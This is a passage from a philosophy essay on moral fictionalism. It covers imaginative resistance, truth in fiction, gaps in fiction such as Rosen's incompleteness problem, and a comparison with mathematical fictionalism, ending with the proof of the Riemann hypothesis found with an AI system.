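Accepting that something happens in a story is different from imagining it. *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance* (Liao, Strohminger and Sripada, 2014) points out that someone who reads a plot summary of *Oedipus* may accept that Oedipus discovers his lover is his mother without imagining it. A person watching the play may imagine what would have happened if he had never found out, without thinking that this is part of the play. For a moral fiction, the fictionality puzzle matters more than the puzzle about imagining,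 because it concerns what the fiction contains.

Some philosophers deny that the fictionality puzzle exists. On Kathleen Stock's extreme intentionalism, whatever the author intends readers to imagine is true in the story, so Craig did the right thing and readers are just failing to imagine it. *Imaginability, Morality, and Fictional Truth* (Todd 2009) also denies that there is a real puzzle. As Stear reports the argument, a villain can be in two places at once in a story even if a reader who knows no quantum mechanics can't imagine it. Stear agrees about the villain, because the fault lies with the reader. But if competent, attentive readers keep failing to imagine something and nothing about them explains it, he thinks we have good reason to look for the fault in the story. This seems right, but it makes his argument depend on readers reacting alike.

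If Stear is right, the main rules of generation have a problem. Miyazono argues in *Truth in Fiction and Imaginative Resistance* that they all imply Craig did the right thing. For Lewis, the storyteller knows what he reports, so it must be true. Currie's reader would infer that the author believes it, and Byrne's would infer that the author wants readers to imagine it. Both readers can discount a narrator like Huckleberry Finn, who thinks that handling a snakeskin brings bad luck, but nothing in Weatherson's story suggests that the author disagrees with the narrator. Miyazono suggests that what is true in a story may depend partly on what readers are willing to endorse.

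### Why readers balk

David Hume noticed something similar in 1757. He could put up with old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring, but not with poems that described vicious behaviour without condemning it. He wrote, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments".

Modern philosophers took up the problem in the 1990s. Kendall Walton's example was a narrator who says that Giselda was right to kill her baby because "after all, it was a girl". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, Walton suspected that readers can't imagine this. Whether an act is wrong depends on its other features, such as who dies and why, and readers may be unable to understand what it would mean for this dependence to be different. He thought humour works the same way. An author can write that a feeble joke is hilarious, but readers will conclude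 that the narrator has a poor sense of humour.

Tamar Gendler argued in 2000 that readers are unwilling to imagine that Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Readers bring facts about the real world into a realistic novel, and they also take things out of it. Someone who reads a novel about doctors may learn about thyroid disease. When the narrator praises Giselda, the reader suspects that the author is recommending a view about real baby girls, and refuses to imagine it because she would not want to take that view back into the real world.

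Gendler's account fits Hume's complaint, but it explains too little. Stephen Yablo described children on a treasure hunt who need an oval, pick up a five-fingered maple leaf and run off to claim their prize. Readers don't accept that the leaf is oval, although they don't fear that the story will corrupt their views about leaves. For this reason, Weatherson rejects explanations based on our special attitudes to morality. Gendler's account also fits the imaginative puzzle better than the fictionality puzzle, since a reader's refusal to imagine something doesn't obviously stop it from being true in the story. Gendler later gave less weight to what readers want and more to the principles that generate truths in a story.

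Perhaps the claims that readers reject are impossible. In *Imaginability and Possibility*, Tang (2019) argues that people can imagine anything except what is conceptually impossible. Gendler wrote a story to refute such views. In it, God is angry with some mathematicians and decrees that twelve is no longer the sum of two primes. He will relent if they can find twelve righteous people. They find seven in one town and five in another, but seven and five no longer make twelve. Solomon settles the matter by ruling that twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven.

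Tang replies that readers understand this story without really imagining it. Even if so, that doesn't help with the fictionality puzzle. Readers accept that *in the story* seven and five stopped making twelve, so an impossible claim can still be true in a story. Weatherson follows Gendler in rejecting impossibility as the explanation. Error theorists who accept Joyce's argument have a further reason to reject it. They think it is just as impossible for Craig to have acted wrongly as rightly, but readers resist only one of these claims.

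### Weatherson's account

Weatherson explains this with the idea that some higher-level facts hold *in virtue of* lower-level ones. A thing is a television in virtue of what it does, so an author can't make something a television in a story if it is exactly like an ordinary knife. Similarly, if aliens use the words "cat" and "dog" exactly as we do, an author can't make "cat" mean dog in their language. Authors can decide the lower-level facts of a story, but they then have no special authority over which higher-level descriptions apply. The lower-level facts in "Death on a Freeway" are that two people were in the way and that Craig shot them. Nothing in those facts could make the shooting right, so it isn't right in the story.

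This predicts that an author could make the moral claim true by changing the lower-level facts. In Stear's longer version of Giselda's story, the Patriarchy Party has seized power and every girl faces a life of sexual slavery. Stear expects readers to have no trouble imagining that what Giselda does is right, though awful.

But readers could make up facts like these, and Weatherson has to explain why they don't. He says that stories come with an unwritten "That's all" clause, which forbids readers to add, for example, that Jack and Jill were about to start shooting and that Craig acted in self-defence. Stear objects that readers add facts of this kind all the time. If a woman in a story goes to bed feeling ill and her family properly buries her three days later, we assume that she died. Weatherson must therefore explain why the clause applies to Craig and not to her.

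A moral fiction largely avoids this difficulty, because people use it to judge real events. If a real driver shot two people for blocking the road, nobody could defend the shooting as right by supposing that the two had guns, because whether they had guns would be a matter of fact.

Tang has a different objection, which is that a dependence can be real without limiting what we can imagine. Even if people are in pain in virtue of a certain state of their nerve fibres, we can still imagine a creature in that state who feels nothing. Perhaps the dependences that matter are the ones people rely on in using a word. We can use the word "pain" without any view about nerve fibres, but someone who thought it could be right to shoot a person for blocking traffic would seem not to understand "right".

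### Experiments on readers

Kim, Kneer and Stuart, in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, tested whether people resist evaluative claims more than other strange claims. Each of 845 Americans read one short scenario. Three of the six scenarios made an evaluative claim, about morality, humour or beauty, and three made a descriptive one. Each claim came in four strengths. In the scenario about beauty, Picasso's greatest student had painted a canvas entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches. The weakest claim was that the painting was "somewhat beautiful", and the strongest was that it was one of the most beautiful works ever made. Participants rated how strange the claim was, how hard it was to imagine, and whether it would be true in the fiction.

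The results differed for the two puzzles. The strangeness of a claim accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how hard people found it to imagine, and whether it was evaluative accounted for only another 2 per cent. When people judged whether the claim was true in the fiction, strangeness accounted for 6 per cent of the variation and whether it was evaluative accounted for another 13. People could imagine that the yellow canvas was beautiful about as easily as an equally strange descriptive claim, but they were less willing to accept that it was beautiful in the story. This supports Weatherson's view that authors have less authority over higher-level claims, although only one of the six scenarios was about morality.

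Liao and colleagues asked whether genre makes a difference. In their first study, 107 students read a story in the style of a Greek myth. Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a mint leaf that binds her to him forever, and Zeus declares that the trick was just. Students who agreed with Zeus were more likely to say that the trick was right in the world of the story (the correlation was 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match). Among the 33 students who also rated their knowledge of Greek myths, those who knew more were also more likely to say this (0.52). Liao and colleagues suggest that the more knowledgeable students were more willing to let a god's command decide what was right. However, the students gave their own moral opinion last, so their answers about the story may have influenced it.

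In the second study, 30 people read two stories in which a mother gives up her baby girl for sacrifice because a holy man says this will bring back the light. One story was a police procedural set in Texas in 2010, and the other was an Aztec creation myth. People rated their agreement that the mother did the right thing in the world of the story, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.03 for the police story and 4.17 for the myth.

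Genre therefore made a difference, but the average for the myth was barely above the midpoint of the scale. The result also doesn't show that readers judged the myth by different moral principles. In a creation myth, the sacrifice may really bring back the sun, but in a police story the preacher is almost certainly deluded. A reader who applied the same principles to both stories could conclude that only the Aztec mother saved everyone from darkness. If so, genre changed the lower-level facts, which Weatherson's account allows.

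### What readers bring to a moral fiction

If the moral claims in a story have to fit principles that readers bring to it, nobody can fill in a moral fiction at will. Most people don't think that a promise excuses breaking someone's arm, so they would resist the claim that Ben did nothing wrong. The rule that keeping a promise is never wrong would then have exceptions in the fiction, even though somebody wrote it down, and the contradiction in the promised attack would disappear without using Lewis's fragments. The man who lets a child drown in a pond would also act wrongly in the fiction, although neither of its two rules covers him, because readers would supply the principle he violates.

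This limits what a fictionalist can choose. Jaquet expects his utilitarian fiction to count killing an infant as no worse than an early abortion. Even if calculation showed that this rule would do the most good, people might be no more able to go along with it than with the praise of Giselda. The limit may not be permanent, since children who grew up with the rule might accept it.

Error theorists face a harder question because they think the principles readers bring to a story are false. As Stear explains Weatherson's view, readers fail to *imagine* a claim when it violates a dependence they believe in, but the claim fails to be *true in the story* when it violates a dependence that really holds. If error theory is true, nothing makes any act right or wrong. This has two possible results, and a fictionalist can't accept either. Either nothing prevents the narrator from making Craig's act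 right, or, if moral claims in stories always need a real dependence to support them, no moral claim is true in any story.

The principles' authority over the fiction must therefore come from people's dispositions to accept some moral claims and reject others. Yablo's account of the leaf suggests how this could work. He thinks whether certain words apply to something in a story depends on how it strikes *us*, whatever the narrator says. In *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance*, Franzén similarly holds that our actual feelings determine what evaluative words apply to, even in fiction. A joke in a novel is funny only if it is the sort of thing that amuses us, and we need no further facts about humour to explain this.

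An error theorist can't accept all of this account. If our feelings were enough to make killing wrong, killing would really be wrong, and we would make no error in calling it wrong. Joyce would say that real wrongness also requires categorical reasons, which feelings can't supply. But he could say that people pretend there are such reasons, and that their feelings determine which acts they pretend to have reasons against.

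It is less clear that error theorists would keep the feelings. Todd suggests that people who believe in moral facts may be more prone to resistance than people who don't. The explorer who thinks that nothing is tapu would hardly object to a story in which a man touches a polluted object and stays clean. Stear finds Todd's suggestion odd, because what a person condemns is separate from what she thinks moral claims are. Todd's suggestion would be easy to test by asking readers whether they believe in moral facts, but neither Liao and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues did so.

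### Whether readers are alike enough

People differ a good deal in how much they resist. According to the blog post *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance: Many questions and a few answers*, people who hear about Giselda give answers ranging from "I can imagine anything" to "I don't want to even think about it!" Black and Barnes (2017), in *Measuring the unimaginable*, developed a questionnaire to measure these differences. Its reliability was 0.92 out of 1, so the differences are unlikely to come from careless answers.

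Someone who can imagine anything might still agree with everyone else about what is true in the story, so the ratings from the study of the two mothers are better evidence of how much readers agree. If half the readers had answered 1 and half had answered 7, the standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, would have been about 3. It was 2.4 for whether the Aztec mother did the right thing and 2.2 for the mother in Texas. Readers agreed much more about whether each mother *believed* she did the right thing, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.2. They were reading the same few sentences, so the wider spread on what was right probably reflects moral disagreement or different ideas about what the sacrifice achieved. The students' own views of Hippolytos's trick also correlated with their views of what was right in the story, so people who disagree morally will probably disagree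 about a moral fiction too.

Readers also bring prejudices to a story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Adriana Clavel-Vazquez's argument that audiences warm to villainous heroes like Walter White in *Breaking Bad* but resist equally villainous heroines, because the women also violate expectations about how women should behave. If readers' dispositions decide what is true in a moral fiction, it is hard to see how to exclude this disposition. A fictionalist could count only the reactions people would keep after thinking about them.

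Thinking can change a reader's reaction. Bradford Skow describes the children's novel *My Side of the Mountain*, in which a fourteen-year-old runs away to live alone in the wilderness. Months later his father finds him, is impressed, and goes home without him the next day. Skow accepted this when he first read the book, but he thinks most readers who stopped to ask about it would call it bad parenting. They would be applying a principle they already held but had not thought to use. A moral fiction could also settle a question on which people's first reactions differ, if they would agree after thinking it through. An experimenter could look for such agreement by asking the same readers about a case before and after they discussed it.

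In hard cases, though, informed people still disagree after long thought, and an author's verdict may not help. Mahtani (2012), in *Imaginative Resistance Without Conflict*, describes a character, Lucy, who does something morally ambiguous. Mahtani argues that if the author announced that Lucy did the right thing, readers would resist even though they held no contrary opinion. If she is right, an author who added to the two-rule fiction that the settlers act wrongly would meet resistance both from readers who disagree and from readers who haven't made up their minds.

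## What follows when the fiction is silent

Sherlock Holmes has either an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he first meets Dr Watson. Doyle does not tell us which, and presumably never thought about it. Lewis called it "absurd" to suppose that the question has an answer.

In "Truth in Fiction", David Lewis holds that there is no answer to whether Holmes has an odd or even number of hairs on his head, and his analyses give the same result. The number is odd at some of the closest possible worlds and even at others, so neither claim is true in the stories, although it is true in them that the number is odd or even. The analyses assign Holmes no particular blood type for the same reason.

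This matters little for Holmes's hair, but it is more awkward in a moral fiction. In the two-rule fiction, settlers have children on a barren island knowing that the children will have hard lives. If the fiction leaves open whether the settlers act wrongly, then "they either act wrongly or don't" is true in the fiction, but neither "they act wrongly" nor "they don't act wrongly" is. A couple deciding whether to have children would get no help from it.

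### Rosen's problem

Philosophers first noticed how much trouble silence can cause in another kind of fictionalism, which concerns possible worlds. They often explain what is possible in terms of these worlds, so that "there could have been blue swans" becomes "there is a possible world that contains blue swans". Lewis thought that all these worlds really exist, while *modal fictionalists* treat them as a useful fiction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Fictionalism* (2002) explains, modal fictionalists usually accept that there could have been blue swans and deny only that there is a world that contains them.

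In 1990 Gideon Rosen worked out a version of this view that used a slightly modified form of Lewis's own theory as the fiction. He linked the literal claims to the fictional ones as follows.

- There could have been blue swans if and only if, according to the fiction of possible worlds, there is a world that contains blue swans.

Rosen saw that such links go wrong on questions that Lewis's theory leaves open. For example, Lewis did not say how many separate physical objects a single world can contain. Let κ be some enormous infinite number. It is not true that, according to the theory, some world contains κ objects, so by Rosen's link it is not true that there could have been κ objects. But it is also not true that, according to the theory, no world contains κ objects, so by the matching link it is not true that there could *not* have been κ objects.

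Someone who believes in Lewis's worlds can say that there is an answer to whether κ objects are possible, but that they don't know it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rosen’s Incompleteness Worry*, this is harder for fictionalists to say. If what is possible depends on what the story contains, and the story contains nothing about κ objects, there is no further fact that fictionalists could fail to know.

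In *Fictionalist Strategies in Metaphysics*, Skiba and Woodward present Rosen's problem as a derivation of a contradiction. The same derivation works for a moral claim. Let M be a moral fiction that is silent about the settlers.

1. It is not the case that, according to M, the settlers act wrongly.
2. It is not the case that, according to M, the settlers do not act wrongly.
3. The settlers act wrongly if and only if, according to M, they act wrongly.
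4. The settlers do not act wrongly if and only if, according to M, they do not act wrongly.

Claims 1 and 3 entail that the settlers do not act wrongly. Claims 2 and 4 entail that this is false, so they do act wrongly. Since 1 and 2 state only that M is silent, a fictionalist must either give up one of the links between the fiction and the truth, 3 or 4, or deny that M is silent.

### Which moral fictionalists face the contradiction

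Joyce, who thinks that nothing is wrong, would reject the links. According to M, it is wrong to break Carl's arm out of spite, so a link like 3 would make it *true* that this is wrong. In the blog post *An argument for conditional excluded middle*, Williams (2006) derives the same contradiction for any fiction with gaps and concedes that an error theorist will find such links "crazy".

A force fictionalist like Joyce can use a weaker link. Within the pretence, it is correct to say that the settlers act wrongly if and only if they act wrongly according to M. If M is silent, it is incorrect to say that they act wrongly and incorrect to say that they don't. These results are consistent because a speaker can avoid both mistakes by saying nothing. Joyce's fictionalists can therefore consistently accept that neither claim is true in the fiction, as Lewis did for Holmes's hairs.

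Content fictionalists are in more danger. If "the settlers act wrongly" is short for "according to M, the settlers act wrongly", then 3 is trivially true, since both sides state the same thing. Whether 4 is true depends on what "the settlers do not act wrongly" is short for. If it means that M contains the claim that they don't act wrongly, 4 is trivially true too. If it means only that M doesn't contain the claim that they do, 4 is false.

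A content fictionalist can use this ambiguity in her defense. As Skiba and Woodward explain, Skiba has suggested that the apparent contradiction is really the consistent claim that the fiction contains neither the original claim nor its negation. Woodward made a similar suggestion, and Williams objected in the comments under the blog post that if the contradiction had a harmless reading, we would expect to be able to hear it. "It isn't wrong, and it isn't not wrong" sounds contradictory, but a person could also say it with a shrug to mean that the question has no answer.

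*Fictionalism and the incompleteness problem* (Skiba 2017) argues that the problem affects fewer kinds of fictionalism than others had thought. Skiba rejects the reasons given for extending it to fictionalism about numbers or about composite objects such as tables. He also argues that any fictionalist who does face the problem can copy the best reply open to modal fictionalists.

Modal fictionalists can reply by using facts about what is possible to fill the gap. They believe there are such facts, so either there could have been κ objects or there could not. They can stipulate that the fiction contains a world with κ objects if there could have been that many, and no such world otherwise. The fiction then settles the question, even if nobody knows what the answer is.

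It is hard to see how a moral fictionalist could copy this. Joyce has no moral facts to fill the gaps with. Content fictionalists accept moral truths of a sort, but they think these truths consist in what M contains, so they would be using the contents of M to decide the contents of M.

### Claims that are neither true nor false

Rosen was inclined to say that where the fiction is silent, the corresponding claim about what is possible is neither true nor false. Because he kept the links between claims about what is possible and claims about what is true according to the fiction, he had to say the same about the second kind of claim. That seems mistaken. Skiba and Woodward point out that readers of *American Psycho* never learn Patrick Bateman's favourite colour. Someone who said that according to the novel it is blue would be saying something false.

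Daniel Nolan, who wrote the encyclopedia's discussion of Rosen's problem, prefers to accept that the claims with a story operator are false and to restrict the links. For any claim P, his amended link is as follows.

- P if and only if, according to the fiction, P, unless the fiction is silent about P, in which case P is neither true nor false.

For modal fictionalists, the second P would be a translation of the first into talk of possible worlds. The contradiction about the settlers now disappears, because the two links apply only to questions that M settles. Neither "The settlers act wrongly" nor its negation has a truth value.

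Nolan admits the drawback that "Either the settlers act wrongly or they don't" is still true although neither half of it is. His amendment also leaves too little room for ignorance. People who disagree about the settlers think there is something they have yet to find out, but on Nolan's account, anyone who sees that M is silent already knows all there is to know about the case.

Skiba and Woodward call such gaps ad hoc, since modal fictionalists have no reason to believe in them except to avoid contradiction. This complaint is weaker in the moral case, because Kalderon did not need Rosen's problem to conclude that moral reasons can run out.

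A simpler solution is to keep 3 and drop 4. If the settlers act wrongly only when M makes it so, and M does not make it so, then they do not act wrongly. Nolan notes that Rosen's original links already have this consequence in the modal case, where they imply that there could not have been κ objects. But "not possible" should mean the same as "necessarily not", and the fiction doesn't make it true that every world lacks κ objects. The same problem arises in the moral case for "not wrong" and "permissible". If an act is permissible only when M makes it permissible, what the settlers do is neither wrong nor permissible. Streumer and Wodak could accept this, since they already deny that whatever is not impermissible is permissible. But most people would be surprised to learn that the settlers do nothing wrong merely because nobody had written a rule about them.

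### Settling the open questions by decree

Nolan also points out that a fiction does not have to leave relevant questions open, because its inventors can stipulate whatever is needed to settle them, including the answers themselves if necessary. A *completion* of a fiction is a consistent way of settling everything it leaves open, and a group with a moral fiction could choose one and add it to the fiction. The easiest choice is a *closure rule*, such as "whatever is not forbidden is permitted".

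In many hard cases, one side thinks an act is wrong and the other thinks it is not. If the rest of the fiction doesn't settle the question, this closure rule always favours the second side, however good the first side's arguments are. The opposite rule, "whatever is not permitted is forbidden", would always favour the first. A group that adopts either rule has switched to a new fiction rather than discovered what its old one implied about the settlers, and the people who lose by the switch may reasonably ask why they should accept it.

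The permissive rule is also safe only if the fiction already contains nearly all the prohibitions people want. Otherwise it permits people to watch a child drown, as the permissive reading of Analysis 1 did. The fiction's writers would have to think of every such case in advance, and a group that could do this would have little need for the rule. People might also reject the result, since readers often reject a moral claim even when the narrator makes it.

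Even a closure rule leaves some questions open. We cannot apply it to an act without knowing whether the fiction forbids that act. It is unclear whether the two-rule fiction forbids telling Ann's attacker where she was hiding, so the rule cannot clear the neighbour who did so. The rule also covers only what is forbidden or permitted, not which of two wrongs is worse or how much a wrongdoer owes the victim.

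Permission also becomes harder to establish than wrongness. One prohibition is enough to show that an act is wrong, but to show that an act is permitted under the closure rule, a judge has to be sure that nothing in the fiction forbids it, even implicitly. Under the two-rule fiction, for instance, a judge who did not know about lead poisoning would wrongly permit lead paint in a nursery. A closure rule can therefore give a well-informed judge many questions to answer correctly, though most of the knowledge needed is about the world and the existing prohibitions.

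A group could instead choose a completion that depends on the facts, such as a rule that where the other rules are silent, an act is wrong if and only if some alternative would have produced more happiness. The settlers' case would then depend on how happy their children would be and what else the couple could have done. Nolan makes a similar point about modal fictions. If a fiction's content depends on facts about the actual world, it may be hard to find out what is true in the fiction, but this does not make it incomplete. A judge who predicted happiness better than other people would be better at answering moral questions within the group's fiction. Getting the group to agree on the rule would be difficult, because people who disagree about the settlers will notice which side it helps.

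Finally, a group could appoint a judge, human or artificial, and stipulate that whatever the judge decides is true in the fiction. This would settle any question put to the judge, but the judge would be making answers true rather than tracking answers the fiction already had. Since the judge could not be mistaken about the open cases, answering them correctly would take no skill.

### Woodward's conditional

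Woodward has another solution, which Skiba and Woodward describe in their survey. He reads "according to the fiction, P" as the conditional "if the fiction had been true, P would have been true." Whether a fiction can be silent then depends on how such conditionals work, which Lewis and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker disagreed about.

Suppose nobody ever flipped a particular fair coin. If somebody had flipped it once, would it have landed heads? Worlds where it lands heads seem no closer to ours than worlds where it lands tails. On Lewis's theory, it is therefore false that the coin would have landed heads, and also false that it would have landed tails. On Stalnaker's theory, one or the other of these claims has to hold, because he accepted *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that for any A and C, either C would have been true if A had been, or C would have been false if A had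 been.

Woodward sides with Stalnaker. Either the settlers would have acted wrongly if M had been true, or they would not have. So M contains one of the two claims, and the derivation of the contradiction cannot begin.

It still seems that nothing settles which claim M contains. Williams agrees and says that which one it contains is *indeterminate*. One way to make sense of this is to consider all the completions of M. On some, the settlers act wrongly, and on others they do not, so neither verdict is determinately true. But on every completion they either do or don't, so that much is determinately true. Lewis's theory of fiction also makes the "or" claim true without making either half true. But Lewis would say that "according to M, the settlers act wrongly" is false, while Williams would say that it is indeterminate whether it is false.

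Williams instead used the argument to defend conditional excluded middle. If fictionalism is right about anything, and every useful fiction has gaps, then we need the principle to avoid a contradiction. The philosopher Carrie Jenkins replied under the post that the same contradiction arises on any reading of "according to the fiction", conditional or not, that allows gaps. She thought the problem more plausibly lay in the links between the fiction and the truth.

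Jenkins's reply seems right for moral error theorists. They never accepted the links, so they have no contradiction to avoid and no need for Stalnaker's principle. They need some other reason to believe that a moral fiction settles every question, and the way people talk about ordinary stories may provide one.

### One world for each fiction

*Fictional Reality* (Blumberg and Holguín 2024) defends the view, which Lewis found absurd, that exactly one world is the world of the Holmes stories. Holmes has a definite number of hairs in that world, as any real person does, so it is true in the stories that he has that number. Nobody can know what the number is, and Doyle couldn't have known either.

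Blumberg and Holguín's main example is the last episode of the American television series *JAG*. Two characters, Mac and Harm, are engaged but have jobs in different countries. They agree that one of them will resign, and their friend Bud flips a fair coin to decide which. The series ends with the coin in the air. Blumberg and Holguín ask us to assume that the writers never had any view about how it landed.

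A viewer who knows all this cannot know that the coin landed heads, but she can wonder whether it did, hope that it did, and think it 50 per cent likely. If Bud had used a coin that was twice as likely to land heads as tails, she could reasonably think that it landed heads.

This is difficult to explain on Lewis's account. When the viewer thinks about whether the coin landed heads, she is thinking about whether this is true in *JAG*. Lewis held that it is true in *JAG* only if the story somehow settles it, and she knows that the story does not. She should therefore give heads a probability of zero and stop wondering. By the same reasoning, she should give tails a probability of zero, although she is sure that the coin landed one way or the other.

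Truth-value gaps do not seem to help. Many philosophers think that "the king of France is happy" is neither true nor false, because France has no king. People who know this do not wonder whether he is happy or think it 50 per cent likely that he is. If "Bud's coin landed heads" had the same status, people should treat it the same way, but they don't.

Blumberg and Holguín conclude that if something is not true in a story, then its negation is. Each story can therefore have only one world. Suppose the Holmes stories had two worlds, and Holmes had an odd number of hairs at one and an even number at the other. Neither claim would hold at both worlds, so neither would be true in the stories, which is the result they want to avoid.

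They use Stalnaker's conditional to identify the world of a story as the one that would have been actual if everything the story settles had been true. Where several worlds fit equally well, they suggest the selection among them is arbitrary. This would also explain why nobody can know the answer, since no evidence bears on the result of an arbitrary selection.

They deny that this is ordinary vagueness. If George is a borderline case of baldness, "yes and no" is a natural reply to the question of whether he is bald, but it would be a bizarre reply to the question of whether Holmes has an even number of hairs.

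Their view has one possible exception. They imagine a novel by Borges about a red cube that is neither scarlet nor not scarlet. They would accept that the story contains no answer to whether the cube is scarlet if an author could make this true in it. Someone writing a moral fiction might use this exception by stating that the settlers' act is neither wrong nor not wrong. But most moral fictions would contain no such statement, and on this view those fictions would settle every question.

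### Whether wondering needs an answer

Blumberg and Holguín also argue from pairs of sentences that seem to mean the same, such as "Every character in *The Breakfast Club* failed the test" and "No character in *The Breakfast Club* passed the test". We would expect this if each character either passes in the film or fails in it. If the film could leave a character's result open, it could be true that no character passed but false that every character failed.

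Todd, Rabern and Schwarz show in *Illusions of Commutativity* that this kind of evidence would also support a false conclusion. "No one who is here should leave" seems to mean the same as "Everyone who is here should stay". If it did, then for any act, either you should do it or you should not do it, and no act would be optional. But it makes sense to tell someone that she may eat pizza and may also refrain from eating it. The two sentences about leaving seem equivalent only because we tend to forget the people who are free to leave or stay.

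They think stories are similar. "Nobody who survived the first season of *Lost* survived the second" sounds equivalent to "Everybody who survived the first season died in the second." But they doubt we should infer from this that the plot of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* settles exactly how warm it was when the caterpillar ate the pears.

This is the best objection to the argument from sentence pairs, but it does not explain why the viewer of *JAG* can think heads 50 per cent likely. Make-believe may explain that. A viewer absorbed in the episode makes believe that she is watching real events, in which the coin landed and she did not see which way. A witness in that position should think heads 50 per cent likely. If so, her wondering is part of the make-believe and does not require there to be an answer, just as a cinemagoer's fear does not require there to be a monster.

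Blumberg and Holguín consider someone who interrupts the viewer to say that the writers left the result open, so there is no fact of the matter. They reply that "fact of the matter" is a half-technical phrase. In ordinary words, they say, the interruption should be "you ought to be certain that it didn't land heads", which sounds wrong. But if wondering is part of the make-believe, we would expect this to sound wrong, because within the make-believe nobody has any reason to be certain of tails.

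Actual viewers could also wonder what the writers would decide. The magazine *Country Living* later reported in a headline that another series, *NCIS: Los Angeles*, would reveal who won the toss.

The view also requires facts that nothing explains. Todd and colleagues imagine a hundred identical fair coins that nobody ever flips. If Stalnaker's principle is literally true of them, there is a fact about how each coin would have landed. The first might have landed tails and the second heads, although nothing about the coins or the rest of the world explains the difference. Blumberg and Holguín accept that they need facts of this kind about every story. They invite doubters to read their argument as a conditional one, that there must be such facts if people are not systematically mistaken about what it is reasonable to wonder. It seems easier to believe that people sometimes fail to notice that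 they are wondering within a make-believe.

### Hard cases with answers that nobody can know

People's uncertainty about hard moral cases isn't enough for Blumberg and Holguín's argument to show that a moral fiction settles them. Someone may say that she is 70 per cent sure the settlers act wrongly, but most people who say such things believe that there are moral facts and are wondering about those. The argument needs a fictionalist who knows that nothing in the fiction settles the case and still finds it reasonable to give probabilities.

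It is not obvious where an error theorist would get these probabilities. The viewer of *JAG* knows how often real coins land heads. Blumberg and Holguín also think Elizabeth Bennet, the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, is more likely to die in her seventies than to live to 110, and real lifespans support this. But the error theorist has no record of actual wrongs to consult. She could estimate how likely people are to condemn the settlers, which is different from how likely it is that the settlers acted wrongly.

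If Joyce is right that moral facts are impossible, we also face the difficulty that finding the world of M would require asking what would have been the case if something impossible had been true. Blumberg and Holguín leave it to others to explain how such conditionals work. On the standard account they are all trivially true, so every claim would again be true in M.

Suppose they are right anyway, and exactly one world is the world of M. Then every hard case has a right verdict in the fiction, so when two people disagree about the settlers, one of them is right. But if nothing the group put into the fiction settles the case, neither of them can know which.

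An AI system would have the same problem. It might say that the settlers act wrongly, and this might be true in the fiction, but that would not be why the system said it. More intelligence or data would not help, since no evidence bears on an arbitrary selection. If two systems gave opposite verdicts on a hundred such cases, one would probably get more right than the other, but only by luck, and nobody could find out which one it was.

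This applies only to cases that are really open. The community's shared beliefs may settle some hard cases without anyone having noticed, and a judge who reasons better can discover the verdict in those. Telling them apart from the open cases takes skill, which a judge could have whether Lewis is right or Blumberg and Holguín are. On Lewis's view, a judge who recognises that the fiction is silent about the settlers knows everything about what it contains on that question, while on Blumberg and Holguín's view there is one more truth, which the judge will never know. On both views, the judge should decline to give a verdict.

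## Two comparisons: mathematics and literary criticism

Some philosophers think mathematics is a useful fiction too. If they are right, AI has already answered questions about a fiction that people had failed to answer for more than a century, and we can ask whether a moral fiction has the features that made this possible. Literary criticism is a different case, because critics argue about questions that a novel does not settle outright and often think one answer is better than another.

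### Numbers as a useful fiction

Mathematical platonists believe that numbers exist outside space and time, and that "3 is prime" describes one of them. Mathematical fictionalists agree that the sentence is meant to describe such an object, but they deny that any exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008), they think "3 is prime" is untrue for the same reason as "the tooth fairy is generous". Hartry Field introduced the view in *Science Without Numbers* (1980), and Mark Balaguer and Mary Leng have developed other versions.

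In *Should the Mathematical Fictionalist be a Moral Fictionalist Too?*, Leng (2020) holds that any fictionalist must explain what we use the fiction for, and why we should expect it to work if it isn't true. Mathematical fictionalists mostly agree that we use mathematics to describe and predict the physical world. Field explained why it works by arguing that mathematics is *conservative*. Let N be a scientific theory that does not mention numbers, S a mathematical theory, and A a claim about the physical world. If A follows from N and S together, then it already follows from N alone. So adding S to a true N cannot lead to a false conclusion about the physical world, and only makes the conclusions easier to reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* quotes Carl Hempel's comparison of mathematics to a juice extractor, which gets out only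 the juice that was already there.

Field sketched a version of Newton's theory of gravity without numbers, but critics doubt that anyone can do the same for all of modern physics. Balaguer and Leng think fictionalists don't need such versions. Balaguer argues that numbers would not cause anything even if they existed, so the physical world could be just as science describes it without them. Opponents reply that some explanations need numbers. For example, biologists explain why certain cicadas spend 13 or 17 years as nymphs by pointing out that these numbers are prime, so the insects rarely coincide with other species that appear periodically. The two sides disagree about whether mathematics is true, but both use it to make predictions.

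Fictionalists think neither "3 is prime" nor "3 is composite" is true, so they have to explain why the first is a better thing to say. Field answered that only the first is true *in the story of mathematics*. For him, a claim is true in that story if it follows from the axioms mathematicians accept. The axioms are the story's explicit truths, and the rule of generation is little more than logic.

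### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis established

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months and that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released it instead as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

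According to fictionalists, Alpöge and Claude established that the Riemann hypothesis is true in the story of mathematics. Fictionalists could always have called it trivially true. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain kind lie on a certain line, and if there are no numbers, there are no such zeros to lie anywhere else. But that doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true in the story, which took 167 years to find out. Similarly, the error theorist's claim that nothing is wrong doesn't show whether the settlers act wrongly in the two-rule fiction.

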